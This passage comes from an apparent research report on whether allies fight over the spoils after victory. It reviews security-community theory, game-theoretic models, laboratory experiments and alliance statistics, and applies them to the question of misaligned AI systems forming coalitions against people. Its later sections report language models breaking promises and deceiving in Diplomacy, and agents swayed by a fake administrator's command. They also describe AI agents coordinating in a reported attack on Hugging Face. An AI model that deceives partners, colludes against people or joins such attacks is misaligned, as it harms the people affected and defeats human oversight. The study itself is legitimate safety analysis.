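Cause and effect are harder to separate. Trade and travel may create trust, but people also trade and travel more where they do not expect a war. Duffield notes that allies have less to fear from each other than from outsiders and may therefore be more open to exchange. An alliance could thus help create the community that remains after the common threat has gone. He doubts, however, that anyone can trace NATO's survival directly to these contacts.

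A security community is also different from an alliance. During the Cold War, Norway belonged to NATO and Sweden did not, yet neither expected a war with the other. Former allies could therefore let their treaty lapse and remain at peace. Walt argued that for the treaty to survive, people in the allied countries would also need to see themselves as part of a larger political community. They would then treat a danger to one country as a danger to all, and might keep their commitments even when no danger is in sight.

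### Adler and Barnett's stages

Deutsch's conditions did not specify the order in which trust develops. Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett proposed a sequence in *Security Communities* (1998), a volume they edited. In their account, states first gain a reason to coordinate, which may be a common threat but could also be an economic change or a new idea about how to live together. Contact, organisations and the example of powerful states then help governments learn that they can rely on one another. Mutual trust and a common identity may result.

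They divided the process into three phases:

- **Nascent.** Governments begin to coordinate because they expect some practical benefit, such as better security or cheaper exchange. They need not intend to create a community, and they still check whether the others keep their promises.
- **Ascendant.** Contacts become denser, military cooperation grows and governments become less afraid of each other. Signs of a common identity appear.
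- **Mature.** The members take peace among themselves for granted. In a loosely coupled community they do little more than that. In a tightly coupled one they also help each other and share some of the work of government.

The effect of the enemy's fall therefore depends on how far the relationship has developed. Two states that have cooperated for only a year or two and still rely mainly on their need for each other may return to rivalry, but the enemy's fall should barely affect the expectation of peace between states that have reached the mature phase. Many wartime coalitions last only a few years, so the theory gives little reason to expect them to become communities unless their members already trusted each other.

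States can stay in one phase or fall back to an earlier one, so treating the phases as a timetable can be misleading. Scholars also have not agreed on how much trust a group needs to enter the next phase. The theory would be more useful if researchers could identify a group's phase from evidence such as war plans and opinion surveys, without first looking at whether the group stayed together.

### Democracies before the threat

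In *Collective Identity in a Democratic Community* (1996), Thomas Risse-Kappen argued that Western democracies had begun to form a community before they agreed that the Soviet Union was a danger to them. This reverses the usual account, in which the threat comes before the friendship. In his view, the Soviet threat strengthened their sense of common purpose but did not create it.

He argues that because democratic leaders are used to compromise, legal limits and public criticism at home, they expect similar behaviour from other democracies and are less likely to assume the worst of them. They consult each other, and officials in one country find allies in another. A government that represses its own people does not reassure them in this way. On this view, Soviet conduct in Eastern Europe alarmed the democracies partly because it broke rules they had come to expect each other to follow.

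Walt's theory of threat does not fully explain why West European governments feared Soviet intentions more than American ones. Risse-Kappen argues that they saw the United States as part of their own community. If so, the community should outlast the Soviet Union, because it was not founded on fear of Soviet power.

Wallace Thies argues in *Why NATO Endures* (2009) that members of earlier alliances often feared their partners as much as their enemies, whereas NATO's democracies disagree without fearing each other and even encourage each other to grow stronger.

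Democracies may also keep alliances for reasons unrelated to identity. Duffield mentions in his survey that power usually passes smoothly from one elected government to the next, and that leaders can write commitments into domestic law, which makes them harder for successors to abandon. A long alliance between democracies fits both this explanation and Risse-Kappen's.

The early treatment of West Germany counts against the claim that democracy alone removes fear. West Germany was already a democracy when it joined NATO in 1955, but its neighbours still feared its power. Wallander describes how it agreed to have no general staff of its own and to place its forces under NATO's command. Risse-Kappen could answer that allies trust a democracy only once it has a longer record. That is plausible, but it makes the theory less able to predict how a new democracy's allies will behave.

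### Identity or protection?

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and the fear of it, suggest instead that West European states may have stopped fearing each other because the United States protected all of them. With American troops in Germany, France had less reason to worry about German power, and Germany had less need to build forces that would alarm France. People could then trade, travel and come to think of themselves as a community. If the troops left, the old worries might return.

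Walt doubted that loyalty to an Atlantic community had replaced loyalty to the nation. Because politicians depend on voters at home, he expected most politicians to put those voters first when the two loyalties clashed. He also noted that European elites still thought a return to separate national defence policies was possible.

Western Europe after 1945 is a poor test of these explanations because democracy, trade and American protection all arrived or deepened at about the same time. Other pairs of states offer some help. Norway and Sweden stopped preparing for war with each other long before the United States protected either, so a community does not always need an American protector. Greece and Turkey kept preparing for war with each other even after both had joined NATO and received American protection. According to Wallander, their membership helped keep disputes from becoming a full-scale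 war. Protection seems to have restrained them without making them trust each other. But both countries have had periods of military rule, so Risse-Kappen would not have expected much trust between them.

A protector's withdrawal would be the most direct test of whether its protection or a shared identity had kept the peace among an alliance's members. Military spending alone would be weak evidence, since members might rearm against an outsider in either case. Whom they plan to defend against would be better evidence. If protection had kept the peace, members with a strong neighbour in the alliance should begin to keep secrets from it, station troops near its border or look for partners against it. If they shared an identity, they should plan their defence together and welcome the neighbour's new strength.

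Arguments about who should supply troops and equipment may offer earlier evidence. *Military capabilities and the evolution of the transatlantic security community* uses the debate over Europe's military shortfalls to examine what the community's members think it is for. When states complain that a neighbour is too weak rather than too strong, it suggests a very different relationship between them.

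How long the calm lasted after a withdrawal would also matter. Walt's doubts would look justified if fear returned within a few years. If several decades passed without it, protection would no longer explain the peace, although it might still have allowed the trust to develop.

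## Formal models of allies who may fight over the spoils

Even allies who understand each other perfectly may have reason to fight over the spoils once they have won. War destroys part of what they could share, so some peaceful division would leave them all better off. Formal models are used to examine why victors might still fail to agree on one, and whether expecting a later fight would stop them from allying.

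### The commitment problem

Suppose two victors have spoils worth 1 to divide. Each would have an even chance of winning a war over them, and a war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.4. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that some such bargain exists under very broad conditions. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides did not settle, not just that a state expected to gain by fighting.

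The first of Fearon's two convincing answers is that governments know things about their own strength or resolve that others do not, and they have reason to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russian view without weakening its own plan of attack. Britain had a better idea of Japan's strength because it was Japan's ally. Former allies have often watched each other fight, so they may make this kind of mistake less often, although each can still misjudge what the other is willing to fight for.

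The second answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal that all parties prefer to fighting fails because some party will later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when the parties have complete information about one another, if nobody can enforce the deal.

Suppose A and B have won a war together, and the spoils yield 1 unit a year. B would have a 60% chance of winning a war against A today. But A is recovering faster, and from next year B's chance will be only 30%. A war would destroy a fifth of the spoils, and the winner would keep the rest permanently.

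If they fight now, B can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year and A can expect 0.32, so both would prefer an even split. But next year A could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a war, so it will no longer accept 0.5. That leaves B with at most 0.44 a year, so B does better by attacking now.

A could offer B everything in the first year as compensation. If B values each year at 95% of the one before, this raises B's average return only to 0.468, and B still attacks. If B values each year at 90% of the one before, the average is 0.496 and B accepts. Patience makes war more likely here because a patient state gives more weight to the long period when it will be weak.

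In the model in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), very patient states fight if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in one side's chance of winning and d is the share of the spoils that war destroys. In the example, Δ is 0.3 and d is 0.2, so the two fight because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If B's chance fell only to 40%, the left side would be 0.16 and the two could stay at peace.

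B can have reason to attack A even if it does not expect A to attack it later. As Fearon points out, a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The rising state therefore has reason to limit its own rise. If A gave B enough land or equipment to keep B's later chance of winning at 40%, B would have no reason to attack. This is how Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make gains too.

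### When the spoils are themselves a source of power

Victors often divide things that would help them in their next war. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they feared he would use the islands to demand more, and a bloody war followed.

A concession of this kind does not always lead to war. In a model by Fearon that Powell restates, one side gives up land in small steps. If each step changes the military balance only slightly, the other side always takes just enough to leave its rival indifferent between conceding and fighting, and they never fight. War becomes possible if gaining one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, sharply raises a side's chance of winning. Two victors may therefore find it easier to divide a large plain than to agree on who gets a single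 fortress.

An advantage from striking first can have the same effect. Suppose two equally strong victors have armies close to each other, and war would destroy a fifth of the spoils. If the side that attacks first has more than a 62.5% chance of winning, each can expect more than half of the spoils by attacking first (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). No division can give both of them more than half, so under any division at least one wants to attack.

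Powell also describes how the yearly expense of deterring an attack can lead to war. If two victors split spoils worth 1 a year evenly, but each must spend 0.12 a year to guard its share, each keeps 0.38. A war that destroyed a fifth of the spoils would give each an even chance of holding the remaining 0.8 with no rival left to guard against, which is worth 0.4 on average. They might then fight even though neither expects the balance of power to change.

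These models apply to any two states, and most of the historical examples concern adversaries. Fearon is also cautious about how much they explain. He thinks fear of growing Russian power made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, but doubts that this fear caused the war by itself. Phillips and Wolford apply the logic of shifting power directly to coalitions.

### The alliance puzzle

If allies foresee a fight over the spoils, they may decide that victory is not worth the effort. Economists study this with contest models, in which players exert effort to win a prize. In a common version, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A side that supplies 2 of the 6 units of effort has a one-in-three chance of winning.

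In formal models, two players who ally against a third can end up no better off than if they had fought alone, or much worse off. This is the alliance puzzle, and it arises from two problems that Konrad and Kovenock (2009) note in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*: each ally would like the other to do the work, and the allies may fight each other afterwards.

The puzzle appears with three equal players and a prize of 1, where each unit of effort lowers a player's payoff by one unit, win or lose. Each player adds effort until one more unit would raise its expected winnings by exactly one unit. If total effort is G, an extra unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by the other side's effort divided by G².

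**Everyone fights separately.** Each player spends g, so total effort is 3g and each player's rivals together spend 2g. Setting 2g/(3g)² equal to 1 gives g = 2/9. Each player wins one time in three and has an expected payoff of 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9.

**Two players ally and will share the prize peacefully.** The allies spend a between them and the outsider spends x, for a total of G = a + x. The outsider keeps the whole prize if it wins, so it spends until a/G² = 1. Each ally would get only half, so it stops when x/(2G²) = 1. The outsider therefore spends twice as much as the two allies together. Substituting x = 2a and G = 3a gives a = 1/9 and x = 2/9, so the allies win one time in three. If they split their spending equally, each expects 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9, the same as it would get alone.

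**Two players ally and will fight each other after victory.** The last fight has to be solved first. In it, each ally puts in effort of 1/4, has an even chance of winning and expects 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. Victory over the outsider is therefore worth only 1/4 to each ally, so each stops adding effort when x/(4G²) = 1, where x is the outsider's effort and G is the total effort of all three. The outsider now puts in four times as much effort as the allies together. If a is the allies' combined effort, then x = 4a and G = 5a, which gives a = 1/25 and x = 4/25. The allies win one time in five, and each expects 1/5 × 1/4 − 1/50 = 0.03.

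| | All fight separately | Allies will share | Allies will fight later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of the two players combined | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Effort of the third player | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Chance that one of the two, or their alliance, beats the third | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| Expected gain of each of the two | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Expected gain of the third player | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

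The second column matches the results in Boudreau and Sanders's *Tullock contest alliances with proportional prize-sharing agreements*. It shows how much allies lose when each leaves the work to the other. If the two could commit to acting as a single player, they would spend 1/4 between them, win half the time and expect 1/8 each, which is still only slightly more than each would expect from fighting alone.

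Expecting a fight over the spoils also weakens the alliance beforehand, because the allies value victory less and so put less effort into winning. Even if they think sharing and fighting are equally likely, each expects only about 0.065, well below the 1/9 each would expect from fighting alone. Under these rules, any chance of a later fight makes the alliance worse for its members than fighting alone.

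This is the argument from foresight in mathematical form. It works here only because a player that stays independent can expect 1/9. If staying independent were worth less than 0.03, the player would join anyway.

### What can make an alliance worthwhile

Konrad and Kovenock showed that intermediate budget limits on effort can overcome both problems and explain why alliances form. The limits restrict how much allies can waste on fighting each other, and they may let two players do together what neither could do alone.

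For example, suppose that the prize is worth 1, the side that puts in more effort always wins, ties are decided by lot, and no player can put more than 0.1 into any one fight. If all three fight separately, each puts in 0.1 and expects 1/3 − 0.1 ≈ 0.23. Two allies can put in 0.2 together, which the outsider cannot match. Even if they then fight each other and each puts in the full 0.1 both times, each expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Without the limit, two equal rivals in this kind of fight would on average put in as much effort between them as the prize was worth, so the allies would gain nothing from beating the outsider.

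The outcome also depends on how effort affects the chance of winning. In the original contest, chances are proportional to effort, so pooled effort wins no more often than the same effort spent separately. Giving every player the same limit on effort therefore does not make an alliance better than fighting alone, even if the allies will share peacefully.

Allies may also fight more efficiently together. In Boudreau and Sanders's example, American aircraft supported ground forces in Syria, while troops on the ground found targets for the aircraft. In their model, an alliance lowers the cost of each unit of effort. If it lowers the cost by a quarter and the allies share the prize equally, they win 40% of the time and each has an expected payoff of 0.14, more than 1/9.

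Savings of that size would not make up for a later fight between the allies. If the costs of the joint campaign fell by a quarter but the allies then fought over the prize at full cost, each ally's expected payoff would be only 0.04. The savings would have to reach about four-fifths for an ally to do as well as it would fighting alone. Lower joint costs can thus solve the problem of allies who do too little, but only very large savings would compensate for allies who expect to fight each other later.

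Boudreau and Sanders propose that allies divide the prize in proportion to the effort each contributed. An ally that does less gets less, so it has no reason to leave the work to its partner. With costs a quarter lower, the allies' chance of winning rises to 80% and each has an expected payoff of 0.16. But the victors need a reason to keep to this rule. Boudreau and Sanders suggest that an outside superpower could enforce it, or that allies might respect it because they expect to need each other again. That expectation may be weak if their only common enemy has just been beaten.

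NATO's military spending offers some support for the link between benefits and effort. In studies that Boudreau and Sanders cite, researchers found that the alliance's larger economies spent a higher share of their income on defence in 1960–1966, when American nuclear weapons protected every member. They found no significant relationship for 1967–1992, when NATO relied more on conventional forces and a poorly defended member might invite attack. The relationship reappeared in the 2000s. This pattern fits the theory, but the United States' military commitments outside NATO also affected its spending.

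In Niou and Zeigler's model, rivalry makes allies fight harder, and the weaker ally commits a larger share of its resources than the stronger one. Contest theory therefore does not always predict that foreseen rivalry weakens an alliance. People also do not always behave as that prediction implies. *Brothers in Arms*, by Ke, Konrad and Morath, reports much less free riding among allies in the laboratory than the theory predicts.

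Konrad's survey, *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances*, lists two further influences that are not in the three-player example: information that allies pass to each other and favouritism towards members of one's own group. An ally that values its partner's gains as well as its own has more reason to contribute and less reason to attack afterwards.

### Self-enforcing coalitions

In the alliance puzzle, fear of a later fight discourages players from allying. The same fear can also hold an existing coalition together.

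Tullock argued that a junta, a small group of rulers who hold power by force, would tend to shrink to one man as members plotted against each other. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin later developed a formal theory of such struggles, published in 2008, in which the shrinking can stop earlier. It stops when the remaining coalition is self-enforcing, meaning that no subgroup able to expel the rest would itself hold together afterwards.

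Each member of the alliance has a fixed amount of power. A group with more than half of the total power can always expel the others without any loss to itself, and those it expels lose everything. The survivors share the spoils in proportion to their power, so each member would like fewer partners, as long as it is not expelled itself. No member can make a binding promise about what it will do later.

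Suppose four members have power 3, 4, 5 and 10. The first three have 12 together, so they can remove the member with 10. They will do so only if they expect to survive what follows.

Once the member with 10 has gone, no single member outweighs the other two. Any pair could expel the third, but would then have to live with each other:

- If 3 and 4 expelled 5, 4 would expel 3.
- If 3 and 5 expelled 4, 5 would expel 3.
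- If 4 and 5 expelled 3, 5 would expel 4.

Suppose four allies have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10 and divide the spoils in proportion to strength. The three weaker allies can raise their shares from 14%, 18% and 23% to 25%, 33% and 42% by removing the strongest. Any two of them could then remove the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because it foresees that its partner would remove it next. The three therefore stay together, although none of them has promised anything.

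The strongest member is expelled because of its power. It might offer an alliance to one or two of the others, but its power of 10 outweighs their 3, 4 and 5 individually and in pairs, so whoever accepted would be expelled next. Nobody could rely on a promise of better treatment.

Now suppose the other three have power 2, 4 and 7. Together they have 13 and could still remove the member with 10. But the member with 7 would then outweigh the other two, who have 6 between them, and would expel them, so they refuse to join. The member with 4 is safer with 7 and 10, because no one in that trio outweighs the other two. In the model, 4, 7 and 10 expel the member with 2 and then hold together. The strongest member survives this time because another strong member can check it.

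A coalition's stability can depend on small differences in power. Three members with exactly equal power do not form a self-enforcing coalition, because two can expel the third and then neither can expel the other. Riker's three equal victors are in this position, but a slight difference in power between the two would deter the weaker one, whom the stronger could expel next.

A coalition can become unstable after it has won. Suppose its three members have power 3, 4 and 5. If the strongest took territory that raised its power to 8, it would outweigh the other two together and could expel them. The two weaker members therefore have reason to keep that territory from the strongest, even if the land has little value in itself. They may also hesitate to remove their enemy if they cannot control who takes its land.

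### When promises bind

Binding promises would make some coalitions possible. The member with 7 could promise not to expel those with 2 and 4, and all three could then remove the member with 10 without the two weaker members fearing that they would be expelled next. In the contest model, a binding agreement to share the prize would raise each ally's expected gain from 0.03 to 1/9, and also agreeing on effort would raise it to 1/8.

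But binding promises can also break up a coalition that would have held without them. In the trio with strengths 3, 4 and 5, the middle member refuses to help expel the weakest because it expects to be next. The weakest is safe only because the other two cannot trust each other. If the strongest could bind itself to spare the middle member, the two could expel the weakest and keep everything.

The effect of better commitment therefore depends on which allies can make binding promises to each other. An agreement that covers every ally protects them all, but if only some can make one, it may help them turn on the rest. The same question arises for AI systems that fought together, since a binding deal might include all of them or only the strongest.

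### When the stronger side can lose

Real governments can rarely be certain who would win a war. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the power, as in the contest models. The member with power 7 then has a 54% chance of beating the members with 2 and 4 combined. If it already gets 54% of the spoils, it can expect no gain from attacking, and any losses from fighting would leave it worse off. The coalition that could not survive under the original rules may now survive.

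The way the members share the spoils becomes much more important. If each of the three gets a third, the member with 7 gains by attacking unless war destroys at least 38% of the spoils. Victors of unequal strength may therefore be more likely to fight each other if they divide their gains equally than if they give the strongest member more.

Uncertainty can also remove the protection that the member with 3 had. Suppose that the members with 3, 4 and 5 share the spoils equally and that each war destroys a tenth of what is left. If 4 and 5 attack 3, they win 75% of the time. If they then split the remainder equally, each expects 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.34 of the spoils, slightly more than the third it already has. The member with 5 would gain nothing by attacking 4 afterwards, because a 56% chance of winning the nine-tenths that survive a second war is worth about half of what the two hold, and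 it already has half. The member with 4 therefore no longer expects to be the next victim and has a small incentive to join the attack on 3.

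## Experiments with people and with AI agents

The contest model predicts that allies put less effort into winning a prize if they expect to fight each other over it afterwards. Experimenters can test this by running two contests that differ only in what the allies expect to happen after they win, which is a cleaner test than real wars allow because wars always differ in other ways too.

### Effort against a common enemy

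In *Brothers in Arms* (2013), Ke and colleagues ran a contest between pairs of allies and a lone opponent. Some pairs knew they would split the prize equally if they won, and others knew they would have to fight each other for it. The pairs who expected to fight each other put less effort into beating the opponent. After winning, former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. In a 2012 summary, *Once the conflict is over*, the researchers' own institution, the Max Planck Society, advises allies to agree on how to divide the spoils before the conflict starts.

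A 2010 draft of the study found neither effect. For that version, Ke and colleagues had 240 students in Munich play 12 rounds each. In the main sessions, two allies and a lone player competed for a prize of 450 tokens. Each could spend up to 250, and a wheel picked the winner, with each side's chance of winning equal to its share of total spending.

Two allies who cared only about money would together have spent 50 tokens when they were going to share the prize and 18 when they were going to fight over it. In the second half of the experiment, pairs of allies actually spent about 148 and 134 tokens, a difference small enough to be chance. Former allies then spent about 172 tokens each fighting one another, while strangers in the same kind of contest spent about 180. But only 24 students played as strangers, which is a small group for detecting a difference.

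By 2012, Ke and colleagues were reporting both effects. The findings changed between versions, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies heavily on the results.

The accounts also differ on free riding. In the draft, each ally spent about half as much as the lone player, so the pair roughly matched their opponent. According to the Max Planck Society's summary, the two allies together spent only half as much as their opponent, even when they were sure to share the prize. At that level of spending, they should win about one contest in three. The draft fits better with the same team's next experiment, which used the same kind of contest, because allies who could split the prize equally won 48% of the time.

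### When victors turn on each other

The next experiment, reported in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), had 282 students each play 24 rounds under one of four sets of rules. After a victory, each ally chose privately whether to split the prize or fight the other for all of it. If only one of them wanted to fight, the fight went ahead nine times out of ten.

Players who wanted only money should always have chosen to split. An equal split paid each of them 225 tokens. A fight would have paid 112.5 on average if both had spent the amount recommended in theory. Those who fought actually spent about 165 each, leaving an average gain of 60.

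| | Equal split | 70:30 split | Equal split, private declaration | Equal split, public declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests the alliance won | 48% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Winning players who chose to fight | 13.6% | 32.6% | 16.8% | 14.4% |
| Winning alliances that fought internally | 24.0% | 54.5% | 27.5% | 25.4% |

In about a quarter of victorious alliances, the allies fought each other even when they could have shared the prize equally. More than half of alliances fought when peace would have given one ally 70% of the prize and the other 30%. The computer randomly assigned the larger share only after the victory.

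The ally with the smaller share would have received 135 tokens in peace, more than it could expect from a fight. Yet in the second half of the experiment, players with the smaller share were about 31 percentage points more likely to choose a fight than those with the larger share. Ke and colleagues suggest that people care about how their earnings compare with their partner's, as well as how much they earn.

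The two allies were equally strong in the fight that followed, so the 70:30 split did not match their strength. The experiment therefore does not show that unequal shares provoke fights between allies of unequal strength. In the formal models, giving the stronger ally more can help keep the peace.

The prospect of an unequal split also weakened the alliance against its enemy. In the later rounds, each ally spent about 54 tokens on the joint contest under the equal-split rule and about 17 fewer under the 70:30 rule. Each ally had the same chance of getting the larger share, so splitting the prize peacefully was worth the same on average under both rules. Players most likely spent less because they expected more fights between allies, although some may have disliked gambling on their share.

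Players also seemed to resent partners who had done too little. Someone who had spent 50 tokens more than their partner on the joint contest was about 5 percentage points more likely to choose to fight. The more unequal the two contributions had been, the more both sides spent on fighting each other. These are correlations, because the researchers did not set how much each player contributed. Competitive people may both spend more and fight more.

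### Promises of peace

Under two of the four sets of rules, each ally had to declare before the joint contest whether it would split the prize or fight for it. The declarations were not binding. In one version only the experimenters saw them, and in the other all the players in the contest did.

When others could see the declaration, 89% of allies promised to split, compared with 81% when nobody else could see it. Winning alliances fought about as often with declarations as without them. About one in ten winning players promised peace and then chose to fight when declarations were public, compared with about one in eighteen when they were private. Some players apparently used the public promise to reassure a partner they meant to fight.

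The declarations still predicted behavior to some extent. Players who privately said they would fight their ally over the prize were 24 percentage points more likely to do so than those who said they would split it. They also spent about 40 tokens more on beating the common enemy, so an ally's effort against the enemy did not show that it would share the prize afterwards. In the public version, players whose partner had announced a fight cut their own spending by about 31 tokens. Announcing a fight could therefore weaken the alliance, although public promises to split the prize did not make peace more likely.

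In the published article, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) reported the same main findings on unequal shares, promises and contributions.

### Student players and small stakes

The prize was worth €10, and the students received €25 on average. They played anonymously and changed partners between rounds, so unlike governments, they could not build a reputation for loyalty or punish a particular partner later.

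Most people overspend in contests like this one, possibly because they enjoy winning. With only €10 at stake, that enjoyment could easily outweigh the money, and it probably made internal fights more common than they would be if the losses were serious. The finding that equally strong allies fight more when their shares are unequal may well apply outside the laboratory. The 54.5% rate applies only to these students under these rules and is not a sound basis for estimating how often states fight.

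The experimenters also assigned players to alliances rather than letting them choose whether to join. The results suggest that allies who expect a later fight make less effort, but the argument about misaligned AI systems requires that such allies would refuse to join, which this design could not test.

### Language models playing Diplomacy

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The board game Diplomacy suits these tests well. Seven players each control a European power, negotiate in private and then submit their moves simultaneously, and no rule makes them keep their promises.

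Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets language models play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. To measure reliability, they tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in eight games each. The model being tested always played France, against small models. GPT-4o identified the promises France made and compared them with France's next set of moves.

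Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2% of its promises on average, the lowest rate of the four, and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, the highest. The rates varied more by type of promise than by model:

| Type of promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 10–30% |
| Not to attack | 19–49% |
| To join an attack | 60–78% |
| To support another player's units | 66–76% |

Not every broken promise was a betrayal, because Duffy and colleagues counted a failure to act as a breach, and language models often failed to write valid moves, especially those that support another player's units. A model could therefore break a promise of support by mistake. It could keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, so the 19–49% rate for breaking those promises is probably the best measure of how often models betrayed their partners. That rate is still rough, because when the researchers had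 GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three different settings, the judgements agreed 84% of the time.

Diplomacy is also famous for broken promises, and a model that has read about the game may treat betrayal as good play. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to a group. The Qwen model made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them, a far higher rate than any other model in the study but well below the rates in Diplomacy. When groups of identical agents played without a manager or any messages, Claude agents cooperated every time, Grok agents 16% of the time and Qwen agents never. So how much AI agents cooperate depends heavily on the model and the game.

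### After a common rival has gone

None of these results shows whether language models betray their allies more often once a common rival is defeated. Duffy and colleagues did not compare promises before and after a rival's defeat, and the contribution game had no common enemy.

Some of the Diplomacy findings bear indirectly on the question. Nearly all the models rated the other powers as less friendly as they gained territory. They also broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, who are natural allies early in the game and competitors later. Both patterns would fit the idea that victory turns partners into rivals. But a growing power also has more borders to defend and more opponents who want to stop it, whether or not it has just beaten a shared enemy.

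Good relations may also restrain a model. OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi-K2 when the players could not send messages, but its lead almost disappeared when they could negotiate. Duffy and colleagues had suspected that o3 was reluctant to take territory from powers it was on good terms with. The result is consistent with that, although the test did not measure reluctance directly.

Another experiment tested whether a common enemy could persuade other powers to stop treating it as one. The other powers, all played by Mistral-Small, began by treating Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to change this. An attempt succeeded if a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, which is much less than changing sides. Lies succeeded 11% of the time and a fake administrator's command 31% of the time, while appeals to reason, fairness or empathy had very little effect. Still, a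 coalition of AI agents might break up because its target deceives some of the members, long before there are any gains to divide.

A direct test would be fairly easy to build. The Diplomacy software can replay a single moment of a game dozens of times at a small fraction of the cost of full games. Researchers could take a position in which three powers have allied against a fourth, then compare play when the fourth is at full strength with play when it is nearly destroyed. If the three allies had the same forces and borders in both versions, any rise in attacks among them would be due to the fourth power's weakness. Repeating the test with different models in each seat would show whether the result depends on agents recognising partners like themselves.

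Such a test would also avoid assuming, as most of the formal models do, that every player chooses its best response to the others. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) points out that language-model agents do not necessarily play that way, so it judges collusion between agents by what they and their victims actually gain or lose.

### The Hugging Face incident

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had coordinated on a large scale during the July attack on Hugging Face. This is evidence that many AI agents can work together outside a game, as they would have to in a coalition against people. But these agents came from the same developer and were taking part in the same evaluation. They had no known conflict of goals and no territory or resources to divide after the attack, so they had little reason to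 fear one another. Systems from rival developers with incompatible goals would have to cooperate while each prepared for the others to turn on it.

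## Statistical studies of how alliances end and how often victors fight each other

Governments that turn on an ally can lose a war, so they risk far more than students in laboratory experiments, who lose a few euros when they turn on a partner. Researchers have used records of two centuries of treaties and wars to study what makes alliances more likely to end, and how often states that have won a war together later fight each other.

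### Measuring the risk that an alliance ends

Some alliances are still in force when the data stop, which makes it harder to compare how long alliances last. If the data stop at the end of 2001, researchers know only that a 1985 treaty still in force then lasted at least 16 years. Leaving such treaties out would make alliances look more fragile than they are.

Hazard models solve this problem by estimating the hazard rate, the risk that an alliance ends at a particular moment if it has lasted until then. Suppose 100 alliances begin in the same year, 10 end in the first year and 9 in the second. The hazard rate is 10% in both years, because only 90 alliances were left at the start of the second. An alliance still in force when the data end, which statisticians call censored, counts in the calculation for every year it was observed and then drops out.

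Researchers can estimate how much an event, such as a revolution in a member state, changes an alliance's hazard, meaning its risk of ending in a given year. They usually report the change as a percentage of the original hazard, which is easy to misread. If an alliance has a 5% chance of ending each year and the loss of its enemy raises that hazard by 60%, the new risk is 8% a year, not 65%. Its chance of lasting another ten years falls from 60% to 43%.

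### Disagreement in the 1990s

James Morrow (1991), in *Alliances and Asymmetry*, argued that states whose power is changing are more likely to end their alliances, and his data supported this. He also found that alliances between a major and a minor power last longer than others. He attributed this to an exchange in which the minor power gets protection and the major power gets some non-military benefit. If so, the major power may lose little when a common enemy weakens, because it never relied much on its partner's army.

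In *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (1996), Kurt Taylor Gaubatz reasoned that democratic leaders have stronger incentives to keep their commitments, and he found that alliances involving democracies last longer.

*Testing Alternative Models of Alliance Duration* (Bennett 1997) compared several explanations at once, using 207 alliances from 1816 to 1984. Bennett found support for some explanations based on domestic politics and on the trade-off between security and freedom of action. The idea that states ally to pool their strength did less well, because he found some support for one of its predictions but the opposite of another. According to *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006), Bennett's results did not support Morrow's finding on unequal allies. Nor did he find a significant link between regime change and the end of alliances, or support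 for a hypothesis about changes in the power of allies relative to their enemies.

Bennett also found that alliances seem to become more likely to dissolve the longer they last. This is surprising because fragile alliances tend to end early, so the average risk among those that remain should fall over time even if age has no effect on any single alliance. Many treaties run for a fixed term, which may explain part of the rise.

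The result gives no sign that age protects an alliance, but it is weaker evidence against theories of institutional persistence because Bennett used the passage of time as a stand-in for institutions. An old treaty may have no staff or joint command.

Both Morrow and Bennett divided each alliance's life into five-year periods and looked for changes in the period when it ended. If an ally declined slowly over 20 years, this method might detect little change in the last five.

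### How 304 alliances ended

Leeds and Savun instead compared each year of an alliance with the year it began, and distinguished between the different ways an alliance can end. Their working paper covers 304 alliances between two states, formed from 1816 to 1989 and followed until 2001.

| How the alliance ended | Number | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 105 | 8.8 years |
| Renegotiation of the main obligations | 75 | 14.3 years |
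| Fulfilment | 47 | 7.9 years |
| A member's loss of independence | 33 | 11.2 years |
| Still in force, or replaced by a treaty with the same obligations | 44 | – |

In a violation, a member breaks a major provision or renounces the treaty before its agreed end. In a renegotiation, the members change what they must do if war comes, for instance by replacing a promise to defend each other with a promise to consult. Both count as premature termination, and together they ended 180 of the alliances, or 59%.

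Because of this distinction, the same event can be recorded differently for different alliances. When Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Leeds and Savun recorded a violation of Germany's alliance with Austria, because Germany had broken it. They recorded Austria's alliance with Hungary and Italy as ending through Austria's loss of independence, because neither Hungary nor Italy was to blame.

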